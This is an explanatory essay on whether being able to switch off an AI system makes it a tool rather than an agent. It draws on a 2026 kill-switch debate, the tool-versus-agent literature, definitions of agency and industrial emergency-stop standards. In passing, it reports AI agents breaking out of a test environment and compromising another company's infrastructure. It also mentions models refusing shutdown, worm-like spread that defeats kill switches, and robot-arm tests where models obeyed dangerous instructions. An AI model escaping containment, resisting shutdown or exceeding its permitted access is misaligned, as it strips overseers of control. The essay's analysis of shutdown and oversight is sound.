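# Tools, robots and autonomous AI agents: does it matter whether we can turn them off?

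## The claim that a machine we can switch off is only a tool

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly work as agents. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal set by a person, usually over many steps. With a tool, such as a hammer or a spreadsheet, the person using it chooses what to do. Robots, which are machines with sensors and moving parts that act physically with some autonomy, can be tools or agents.

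As these systems do more without a person's involvement, people want a simple test of when a machine stops being a product and becomes something independent, and many choose the off switch. Their claim, the switch criterion, is that a system people can turn off is a tool or product, however clever it is, while one they cannot turn off is an independent agent. "Independent" here means not being subject to another party's power to stop or redirect one, whether or not that party ever uses the power. An autonomous system need not be independent, since it can run for days without anyone's involvement while its owner can still switch it off.

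The criterion is appealing because it relies on something everyone has done, turning off a machine, and requires no view about consciousness or intelligence. It also seems to settle the worry that a machine could get out of control, because people could turn it off.

### The "kill switch" debate of September 2026

The off switch became a national political issue in the United States in September 2026. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how, in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (WYSO, 2026) reports that a researcher at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then resigned over the risk of human extinction, and that on September 12 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies and governments to slow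 the improvement of AI.

In the transcription given in Raw Story's *'So striking': Trump's 'little robot' quip amid AI uproar alarms analyst* (2026), President Donald Trump says of AI systems that go rogue, "We'll always have something to stop them, right?" and describes that something as "a little gear". An article in the Bulgarian newspaper Standart, *Тръмп издаде голямата "малка" тайна за изкуствения интелект*, places the remark in an interview with the British channel GB News, broadcast on September 3, and reports that Trump also said that people make these machines and that it will always start with us. In this view, an AI system is an appliance that people build and can shut down if they come to dislike it.

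Trump's critics attacked the remark but still focused on whether we can turn AI off. The Poke's *Donald Trump was asked how he’d stop AI destroying humanity* (2026) reproduces a post in which Senator Bernie Sanders replied that there will be no "little gear" to protect humanity from an uncontrolled AI and called for a pause in development. Representative Ted Lieu, who supports a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, said that "humans must be able to turn off all AI models and agents", according to CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax': President Trump Pushes Back Against AI Alarmism*.

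Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, was more tentative. In a BBC interview published on September 14, he said that most AI laboratories have ways to shut down their systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Jack Clark* that Clark then asked whether the law should require a kill switch and whether it should be "verifiable by a third party". Clark said society might eventually want to pass rules on this, but he did not demand legislation.

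These speakers disagree about whether a switch exists and who should check it. None of them asks, in these remarks, how much we could conclude from a working switch. But it would be wrong to attribute the whole switch criterion to any of them. Trump comes closest, but he was offering reassurance rather than a theory of what machines are.

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk of May 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing supposed that machines might come to think more intelligently than people do. Even if we could keep them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, we should as a species feel greatly humbled. Control of the power would keep people in charge, but the machine might still be their intellectual superior. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals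 and machines, worried that people might not be able to intervene in time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in the journal *Science* in 1960, he warned of machines whose action is so fast and irrevocable that people lack the information to intervene before it is complete. He argued that anyone who starts such a machine had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Wiener compared the situation to driving, where a car with working brakes may still hit a wall before the driver can react and stop it.

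### Two arguments under one name

Turing was concerned with who holds power over a machine, and Wiener with whether people can prevent the damage it does. The switch criterion combines these two concerns. It contains two claims, and people move from one to the other without noticing, so it helps to write each out as an argument.

The classification argument concerns what a thing is:

1. An independent agent is not subject to anyone else's power to stop or redirect it.
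2. People have the power to turn this AI system off.
3. So this system is not an independent agent.
4. An AI system that is not an independent agent is a tool or product.
5. So this system is a tool or product.

Lines 1 to 3 are hard to fault, because line 1 does little more than define "independent" and turning a thing off is one way of stopping it. Line 4 is easier to dispute, because it rules out a system that chooses its own actions but that people can still stop. An agent is ordinarily described as something that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal, and that description doesn't mention whether it can be switched off. Anyone who accepts line 4 therefore has to count a system that plans and acts for hours with nobody watching as a mere tool if people can stop it. Researchers disagree about how to define an agent, and some definitions fit line 4 better than others.

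The criterion also includes the converse claim that a system nobody can turn off is an independent agent. The five lines do not establish this. Line 1 gives a condition that every independent agent must meet, but something could meet it without being an agent. For example, nobody may be able to stop a runaway process, even though it makes no choices. The converse needs a further premise, roughly that an AI system becomes an agent by escaping everyone's control, and that premise needs its own defence.

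The safety argument is about what a thing can do. A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of services a society depends on.

1. To cause a catastrophe, an AI system has to keep running until the damage is done.
2. The people who can turn the system off will learn of the danger before then.
3. Once they learn of it, they will turn the system off in time.
4. Turning the system off will end the danger.
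5. So an AI system that people can turn off cannot cause a catastrophe.

Every premise here is a claim about events, and any of them can turn out false in a particular case. Wiener's warning strikes at line 2. Line 3 depends on people's willingness to act, which Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, doubts. He told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch even where building one is trivial, since a shutdown carries competitive and operational costs. Against line 4, Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, describes a case in which AI spreads a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Defenders would then have to interrupt all the copies at the same time, device by device, he says in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*

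The word "cannot" in line 5 is also very strong. A more modest conclusion is that a system people can turn off is less likely to cause a catastrophe than the same system without a switch. That conclusion still holds if lines 2 to 4 occasionally fail. Most people who want kill switches, probably including Clark, need only the modest conclusion, but Trump needs the strong one because he said "always".

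A person can accept one of these arguments without accepting the other. Someone could believe that every existing AI system is a tool and still expect one of them to cause a catastrophe, as people expect accidents from chemical plants. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, holds a similar view. He told the news agency AFP, in a story carried by NDTV, that talk of a kill switch can feed the misleading idea that the greatest risk is AI developing a will of its own, when the more concrete risk is our growing dependence on such systems. Someone could also be sure that a system is an agent and not worry about it, because it runs in a locked room and sorts photographs.

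### What there is to switch off

A modern AI agent is made of parts that several parties control, but both arguments refer to "this AI system" as if it were a single object with a single switch. A hypothetical coding agent that works overnight shows how the parts fit together.

Before leaving the office at 6 p.m., a developer at a small software company asks an AI agent to find and fix an error in the company's invoicing program, test the fix and have everything ready for her review by morning. The agent finishes at 4 a.m.

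The arrangement is built around a model, a trained network made up of a very long list of numbers called weights. The weights do nothing while stored on a disk. To use them, a company loads them onto specialised chips and feeds in text. The model then calculates a likely next fragment of text, adds it to what came before, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Because the model produces only text, or in some cases also images or sound, it cannot open the invoicing program or run a test itself, but it can produce text that amounts to a request to do so.

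The harness is ordinary software that turns those words into action. It calls the model repeatedly, gives it memory and carries out the actions requested in its replies. At six o'clock the harness sends the model the developer's instructions, a list of permitted actions and the format for requesting them. The model replies with a request to read a file. The harness recognises the format, checks the request against the permissions the developer has set, reads the file and adds its contents to a running record of the night's work. It then sends the record back to the model, which produces the next request. A job like this might take several hundred such rounds.

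The model retains nothing between rounds. If a repair fails at midnight and the agent avoids it at one in the morning, that is because the harness stored the failure as text and fed it back to the model. The loop ends when the model outputs a statement that the work is finished, or when the harness reaches a limit on time or spending.

The same command can be harmless or destructive depending on what receives it. If a model in a chat window writes a command to delete old invoices, nothing is deleted unless a person runs it. A harness with the right permissions runs it immediately, unless its programmers required approval first.

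An instance is one running copy of a model or agent. The model company may run thousands of instances of the same weights for different customers, and the developer could start ten coding agents as easily as one. Her agent also needs accounts, meaning the logins and digital keys it uses to access the company's code repository and pay for the model. All these instances run on host computers.

| Part | In the overnight example | Who can halt it |
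|---|---|---|
| Model service | The weights, running on the model company's chips | The model company |
| Harness | The program that runs the loop | The developer, or a colleague with access |
| Instance | This one night's run and its record | Whoever can stop the harness |
| Accounts | Access to the code store and the model service | The software company, and each provider for its own service |
| Host computers | A rented server for the harness; the model company's machines | The cloud provider that rents out the server; the model company |

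The whole arrangement, including the permissions, is the agent's deployment. Perez lists similar components of agents, plus sensors, machinery and human users, and points out that stopping one part may leave the activity running elsewhere. If the overnight agent's developer shuts her laptop, for example, the agent keeps running because the harness is on a rented server. If the model company suspends the account, the harness gets no more replies and the agent can make no more decisions, but a program the agent started at eleven, such as one that re-sends failed invoices every hour, keeps running. If a colleague stops the harness, the night's run ends, but the model continues to serve everyone else.

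Much of the experts' apparent disagreement in September came from this ambiguity. Vermeer told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, while Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* warned that there is no single plug to pull. Both are right, because they were describing different systems. Vermeer meant a system whose location the defenders know, and he considered a global cutoff almost impossible. The Axios article was about powerful systems that run across many computers. According to NDTV, Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, thinks an emergency shutdown is possible in theory and in practice for a centralised system wholly under its operator's control, but much harder once AI programs have permission to act on other software and machines. The developer's agent is close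 to the centralised case at the start of the evening, and each new permission moves it further away.

According to Axios, MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, offers a product called Agent Kill Switch that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. Halting one of these does not necessarily stop the others.

The claim that people can turn a system off is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which part they can turn off, who can do it and when. At two in the morning, one command would end the developer's run, but the developer, who is the person entitled to give it, is asleep. The model company could cut the agent off just as easily, but it does not know that anything is wrong.

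## What separates a tool from an agent

Line 4 of the classification argument is that an AI system people can stop is a tool or product. To judge this claim, we need to know what a tool is. People who study AI have argued about that since at least 2012, and their answers have almost nothing to do with off switches.

### Showing a plan and carrying it out

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew the distinction between tools and agents that most later writers start from. It appeared in his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and a reader reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can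 change the settings and try again, and the route is followed only if somebody drives it.

In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a set of data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including what the action would probably cause and which other actions scored well, while the agent carries out the action. He argued that programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it in most software, so they can build a tool version of almost anything. IBM's Watson computer acted as an agent when it competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily have listed its best candidate answers with a score beside each.

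He expected an advanced AI in tool mode to be far safer than the same AI acting as an agent. A program that scores options and reports the scores has no goal that deceiving its user would serve. He distinguished such a program from an AI that has goals but that people keep locked in a box.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Much of the reply defends the institute. He wrote that its researchers would need nearly the same skills to build either kind of AI, that many eminent thinkers had not seen tool AI as the obvious solution, and that choosing between the designs calls for specialists. His more relevant point here is that a programmer has to turn the harmless-sounding idea of showing somebody a plan into instructions a machine can follow. The instructions might perhaps be to pick the explanation that brings the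 user's beliefs closest to the facts, in which case the program already selects its words for their effect on a person.

Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader. Someone asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and it answers that the patient will almost certainly die soon whatever anyone does. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Users cannot always check a tool's output. When a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a search through billions of possible continuations. If a program recommended a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, biologists might be unable to confirm that the resulting protein would fold as predicted.

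The disagreement is about how much a person contributes by reviewing a program's plan before following it. A driver can see that a suggested route uses a road she knows is closed, so she has a real choice about whether to follow it. If she cannot evaluate the plan and follows it because the last hundred worked, her approval adds very little, and the program's calculation determines what happens almost as directly as if the program had acted itself. Karnofsky was right about maps, but his argument is much weaker for plans that nobody can assess.

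Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software normally works as a tool. We notice the programs that consult us and overlook those that don't, such as the ones that reallocate a computer's memory, adjust a car's fuel mix, or place trades within microseconds.

### Why people turn tools into agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will not stick to tools, even if tools are safer, because agents are worth more money and because acting makes a system better at learning.

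The economic argument starts from the time a person takes to approve a machine's decisions. If human checks take up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed of the whole process. More generally, if they take up a fraction h of the time, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/h. In the overnight example from the previous section, approving 300 rounds at one minute each would take the developer five hours, and she would have to stay awake to do it.

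As machines improve, the person may begin to make the results worse. Gwern describes advanced chess, in which human players team up with chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, teams increasingly won by exploiting the other side's human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

His less familiar argument, about learning, is that a program that can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run next or how long to spend on a hard case will often learn more from the same effort than one that takes whatever people give it. Similarly, a medical trial that may stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial needs.

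Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent can match the best tool, because an agent can always report instead of acting. He acknowledges that this assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof is also only about performance, and a hospital might reasonably prefer a slightly weaker system if a doctor reads every recommendation it makes.

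Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, reached a similar conclusion with a much shorter argument in *Tools want to become agents*. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources, the most useful resource may well be the AI itself. For almost any goal, a good enough planner will therefore recommend "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", or a complicated plan with the same side effect.

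A commenter objected that a tool told to do one finite thing and stop would not create an agent that carries on. Armstrong replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop does not limit what the plan contains. He admitted that he could show this only in a toy situation, and that working out how far it extends to the real world was a much longer project.

### Agents that finish day-long tasks

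All three men correctly expected pressure towards agents, or at least towards software that acts without asking. Companies built agents on purpose, without a tool having to persuade them, which was a more direct route than Armstrong imagined. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites announcements by OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Google, and attributes them to what users want and what excites investors.

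METR, a research group in Berkeley that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's earlier estimates. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a time horizon of about 30 seconds, and OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had one of 40 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, though the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours.

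On METR's original chart, the time horizon doubled every four months. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are still growing fast and are getting harder to measure. METR had to add tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a story in MIT Technology Review.

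The people who use such agents value them highly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey asking the company's own researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of the team's computing power and 40% of its staff. OpenAI sells coding agents, so it has an interest in publishing such answers, but they are consistent with how much its researchers use the agents. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices. By then the agents were completing an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March.

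The argument about learning has proved right wherever a machine can quickly find out whether it succeeded. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and receives a score for the results. Newsroom America credits this kind of training with gains in coding and mathematics. The training is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

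Karnofsky was also right that the calculating step and the executing step would stay separate. In the overnight agent, the model writes a request and the harness carries it out. A single setting that requires approval before every action would turn the agent back into something close to his tool. Users have strong reasons to leave that setting off, the same ones Gwern gave.

### Four definitions of an agent

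The distinction between showing and doing is useful in practice, but it assumes we already know which systems calculate in pursuit of a goal. Several researchers have tried to say what makes something an agent.

In *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* (1996), Stan Franklin and Art Graesser proposed an influential definition of an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment and that senses and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't meet this definition because it runs once and stops, and its output does not normally change its next input. A bacterium meets it, and so does a thermostat, though only as the simplest kind of agent.

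When Franklin and Graesser say that an agent pursues "its own agenda", they cannot mean to exclude systems in someone else's power, so the phrase doesn't support the switch criterion. They count a thermostat as an agent, even though whoever sets the dial chooses its target temperature.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. Its example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left.

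Now suppose the experimenter reverses the odds, so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse learns of it. The mouse now goes left, because that has become the better choice. Adapting in this way makes it an agent. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

A thermostat fails this test. If an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room gets cold. The thermostat passes only if we include its designers in the system, because they would have built it differently had they known that the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues take the same view of most programs produced by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts but the finished program is frozen and generally does not.

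The paper also analyses a machine whose decisions a person can override, and its procedure still identifies the machine as an agent. The machine's best way of choosing depends on how the overriding works, just as the mouse's best choice depends on the ice. So on this definition, a person's power to intervene is one of the facts an agent may respond to, and it doesn't stop the system from being an agent.

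Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, try to infer agency from behaviour. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we treat something as an agent when talk of beliefs and desires is a useful way to predict it. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and compares two explanations. On one, the system is a device, which follows rules that link each input to an output. On the other, it is an agent, which does whatever best serves some goal. Orseau and colleagues give the two explanations equal probability at the start, so the starting probabilities cancel out and Bayes' rule becomes:

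P(agent, given the behaviour) = L(agent) ÷ (L(agent) + L(device))

Here L is the likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour under each explanation. In a hypothetical case, the likelihood is 0.08 for an agent and 0.02 for a device. If the observer initially thought the two equally likely, the probability of agency is now 0.08 ÷ 0.10, or 80%. A sceptic who initially gave agency only a 20% chance would arrive at 50%, because 0.2 × 0.08 equals 0.8 × 0.02.

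Their experiments used a triangle that moves around a small grid with four coloured balloons. A triangle that heads for one balloon looks like an agent. One that follows the walls, turning left whenever it meets one, looks like a device. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that they tried the method only in small worlds like this.

Kenton and colleagues raise the deeper problem that the method relies only on what a system actually does. It may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent, since an aim of blocking the water fits the rock's behaviour very well. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further by questioning whether anyone could sort agents from non-agents by their behaviour, even in principle.

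*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why the definitions give different answers. It adopts four conditions from earlier work. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adjusts its behaviour to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. The paper argues that whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on choices the observer makes beforehand, which together form a reference frame.

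Abel and colleagues argue that whether something counts as an agent depends on where we draw its boundary, which goals we treat as meaningful, and what we count as adaptation. If a person is holding a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the room to 20 degrees". To exclude it, we need a further rule about which goals are meaningful. A fixed program is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in its rules counts. The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal proof to later work.

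A claim that a system is an agent can be right or wrong, even though it depends on where we draw the system's boundary and what kind of goal we have in mind. Claims about speed are similar, because they depend on a frame of reference. People who disagree should first check that they are using the same boundary and the same kind of goal.

### Agency, autonomy and persistence

An agent can be capable without running unsupervised or for long. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates agency from autonomy. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where "intention" is used loosely enough to apply to machines. Autonomy is the extent to which developers designed a system to operate without its user. An agent that can use only a calculator but processes sums in the background all day has little agency and a great deal of autonomy. One that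 can browse the web, run code and write documents, but asks its user for feedback along the way, has more agency and less autonomy.

They define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. They illustrate each level with the same agent, which is asked each time to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy.

| Level | Role of the user | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
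| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request, for instance by suggesting searches |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent divide the tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for advice; the user can pause it and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it cannot proceed, such as at a login page, or before a consequential step |
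| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision; the user can read its logs and use an emergency off switch |

The off switch first appears at the top of the scale, where it is the only control the user has left. This is awkward for the switch criterion, because the most autonomous system that Feng and colleagues describe has a working off switch and they still call it an agent. They also regard the level of autonomy as a design choice, since developers can place the same model at any of the five levels without changing its abilities.

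Persistence is also distinct from autonomy. A scheduled script may run every hour for ten years without choosing anything, while the overnight coding agent makes choices for ten hours and then stops. METR's time horizon counts the time a person would need for a task, so it measures neither persistence nor autonomy. The model may take far less time, and its developers could still make it ask permission at every step.

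### A thermostat, a chess engine, a script and a coding agent

Applying the definitions to four ordinary systems shows where the definitions differ. One of the systems is the script from the previous section that re-sends failed invoices every hour.

| | Acts over time on an agenda and affects what it senses later | Would act differently if its actions had different effects | A goal explains it better than a rule | What it needs from a person | How long it runs |
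|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, barely | No, unless we include its designers | Borderline | A target temperature | Years |
| Chess engine | Yes, during a game | Yes, if it searches ahead using the current rules | Yes | Nothing while it plays; someone to make the moves if it only advises | A game |
| Scheduled script | Arguably | No | No | Nothing | Years |
| Overnight coding agent | Yes | Yes for the whole arrangement, no for the weights alone | Yes | A task, permissions and perhaps approvals | One night |

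Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case because the two explanations of it are about equally simple. We can say that it starts the heating below a certain temperature, or that it keeps the room near that temperature.

A chess engine is much easier to describe by its goal than by its mechanism. Orseau and colleagues discuss a similar case, the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" takes one line. But for Karnofsky, a chess program that only displays the move it rates best is a tool, however strong it is. The same program becomes an agent when someone connects it to an online chess site and lets it play.

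Each invoice the script delivers disappears from the list of failures, so its output changes its next input, and it keeps running for years. Franklin and Graesser's definition therefore excludes it less clearly than it excludes a payroll program. Kenton and colleagues' test excludes it more clearly, because the script would keep re-sending invoices even if a fault in the mail system meant that each one charged the customer twice.

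Now suppose the coding agent were in a similar position, and the command that runs its tests began to delete invoices. Once the result came back, a competent model would probably stop requesting that command. The weights are frozen throughout, so if we draw the system's boundary around them alone, nothing has adapted. If we also include the harness and the night's record, the system has changed its behaviour because its actions had new effects. Abel and colleagues would accept both descriptions, but the larger boundary is the useful one for anybody who wants to protect the invoices. It also allows the same model to be part of a tool in one deployment and part of an agent in another.

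We can fill in the table without knowing whether any of these four systems has an off switch, except where it concerns how long they run in practice. Of the definitions considered here, only Feng and colleagues' fifth level mentions an off switch, and the agent at that level has one. None of the definitions supports line 4 of the classification argument.

A defender of line 4 could reply that she means "agent" more narrowly, as a system that nobody has the power to stop. She can use the word that way, but then calling a system a tool means only that somebody can stop it, which we already knew from line 2. The conclusion would add nothing about whether the system plans, chooses its own actions or pursues a goal.

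### The argument over what to call AI now

The public dispute about whether AI is a tool or an agent has the same problem with words. The historian Yuval Noah Harari said in an interview on the American television programme *The Daily Show* that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent". He called it the first technology in history that can make decisions and invent new ideas by itself, and warned that it could take power away from us.

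Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, quotes the remark to reject it. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention and can regulate and reflect on itself, and she argues that machines cannot currently do this. She thinks it is a similar mistake to say that people collaborate with AI, since this treats a person and an artefact as the same kind of being. She warns that when we credit a machine with agency, we take it away from people and, above all, lose sight of those who design and control the machine.

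Harari has the better case if "agent" means a system that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal. The overnight coding agent plainly does that. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that if a screwdriver could devise and execute a plan to leave its toolbox, we should hesitate to call it just a tool. But Harari's claim to a historical first is doubtful, because chess programs have made decisions for decades. Agency alone also doesn't justify the warning about power, since a chess program chooses its own moves without threatening anyone.

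Margaryan has the better case if agency means what we ascribe to people who can answer for their actions. But the overnight agent writes a plan before it acts and revises it when a test fails, which at least look like forethought and self-regulation. Margaryan would need to explain why these do not count, perhaps because nothing matters to the machine or because nobody can hold it responsible. Feng and colleagues avoid the issue by using "intention" for anything that prompts an action, while acknowledging that some people deny machines can have true intentions.

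Neither of them bases the argument on an off switch. Margaryan comes closest when she describes AI as an advanced tool that "should remain firmly under human control". By saying "should", she treats control as something people owe one another when they build and use these systems, an obligation they can fail to meet. If human control were what made AI a tool, an AI that escaped it would no longer be one, and she could not describe the escape as a tool getting away from us.

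## How a body changes the off switch

Most people's idea of an off switch comes from machines with bodies, such as a lamp with a plug or a factory press with a red button beside it. Robots also have bodies, and some now run on the same sort of model as the overnight coding agent. A body changes both what a person has to do to stop a system and what happens when the power goes off.

### What counts as a robot

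The current edition of ISO 8373, the International Organization for Standardization's robotics vocabulary, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning" (ISO, 2021). "Actuated" means that motors or similar devices move it. Autonomy is the ability to perform intended tasks without human intervention, based on the machine's current state and what it senses. An arm that only follows a distant operator's hand movements lacks this ability, so ISO classes it as a "robotic device". A draft of the next edition keeps the same definition of a robot (ISO, 2025).

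ISO's definition of autonomy doesn't mention goals or off switches. ISO also defines an operator as the person designated to start, monitor and stop the robot's intended operation. A machine can therefore be autonomous in ISO's sense without being independent.

Having a body is also separate from being an agent, as four familiar systems show.

| System | Body | How far it chooses its own actions |
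|---|---|---|
| Welding arm running a fixed program | Yes | Hardly at all; a programmer chose each movement |
| Robot vacuum | Yes | Somewhat; it finds its own way around the furniture |
| Driverless car | Yes | A great deal; it picks a route and reacts to traffic |
| Overnight coding agent | None of its own | A great deal; it decides what to read, change and test |

A system passes Kenton and colleagues' test if it would act differently if its actions had different effects. The welding arm fails because it would put its welds in the same places even if the conveyor delivered the wrong part. The coding agent passes, even though it can't move anything.

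A robot vacuum keeps itself running by returning to its charger when its battery is low, then resuming cleaning later. Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite* presents the argument of Peter J. Marshall, a professor of psychology and neuroscience, that nobody panics about this because the behaviour is simple and the designers built it in. The owner can also still switch the vacuum off, so a machine can maintain its own power supply without resisting people who want to cut it.

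The same model can work with or without a body. An article on the Czech news site ČT24, *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku*, describes tests in which a group called RoboHarm connected general-purpose models to a real robot arm and gave them dangerous instructions. Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to stab a realistic child's doll, but only one of 80 requests in four less obviously dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. GPT-6 Astra refused one of 20 requests to stab the doll. In many of the other trials, the arm was too clumsy to finish the task. As robots improve, clumsiness will protect people less, and people will depend more on being able to stop the arm.

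### How an emergency stop works

Engineers have long experience of stopping dangerous machines. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), or ISO 13850, sets out the principles for emergency stops. A single human action must trigger the stop, which must be available at all times and override every other function of the machine. But it must not interfere with other protections, such as a mechanism for releasing a trapped person. The machine then stays stopped until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset itself must not restart it.

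ISO also requires the stop to be designed so that the person pressing the button does not have to consider the effects first. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve go into a machine has no time to work out whether a sudden halt would make things worse. The designer has to work that out beforehand and make sure the stop creates no additional hazards.

A second standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three ways of stopping. *Stop Categories*, in a manual from the robot maker Universal Robots, explains them plainly. *Stop categories*, from the motor-drive manufacturer Lenze, also identifies which are suitable in an emergency.

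| Stop category | What happens | Allowed in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the motors goes off immediately, and the machine coasts or a mechanical brake stops it | Yes |
| 1 | The motors slow the machine in a controlled way, and then the power goes off | Yes |
| 2 | The motors slow the machine in a controlled way, and the power stays on to hold it in position | No |

Only the first of these works like pulling a plug. In a category 1 stop, the robot keeps using power briefly so that it can stop in a controlled way. The IRC5, a controller for industrial robots made by ABB, cuts the power after about one second, according to *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a section of its product manual. If the tip of an arm were moving at 2 metres per second and slowed evenly over that second, it would travel another metre after someone pressed the button.

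Safety engineers do not rely heavily on any of these stops. ISO treats the emergency stop as a complement to other safeguards and forbids designers to substitute it for them. According to Leuze, which makes industrial sensors, the emergency stop ranks below technical protections and changes to the machine's design because a person has to trigger it. A fence around a welding arm protects a worker even if she hasn't noticed the danger, while the button protects her only if she or somebody nearby sees it and reacts.

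People do not always react, even when the button is in front of them. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The stop button was marked, anyone was allowed to press it, and pressing it required no expertise. Line 3 of the safety argument is that people will turn a system off once they learn of the danger, and it failed here even though turning the system off was about as easy as it could be.

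### When cutting the power does harm

Perez also notes that an unnecessary stop can injure people on an escalator. For many robots, an abrupt loss of power is dangerous even when there is a good reason to stop. People need the machine to reach a safe state, in which it does no further harm, and cutting its power does not always achieve this.

A raised load is the simplest case. Leuze warns that gravity can pull down a vertical machine part that has no brake, even after someone has safely shut off its compressed air. ISO notes that brakes and magnetic chucks, which clamp metal parts by magnetism, may need to keep working during an emergency stop. If an electromagnet were the only thing holding a steel plate above the floor, cutting all the power would drop the plate.

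A driverless car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres every second. If someone cut all its power, including to the computer that steers it, the car would keep moving with nothing in control. Even if its brakes came on automatically, it might stop in a fast lane or on a railway crossing. To stop more safely, the car would have to slow down, find a gap and pull over, which would require its sensors, computer and steering to keep working for perhaps half a minute.

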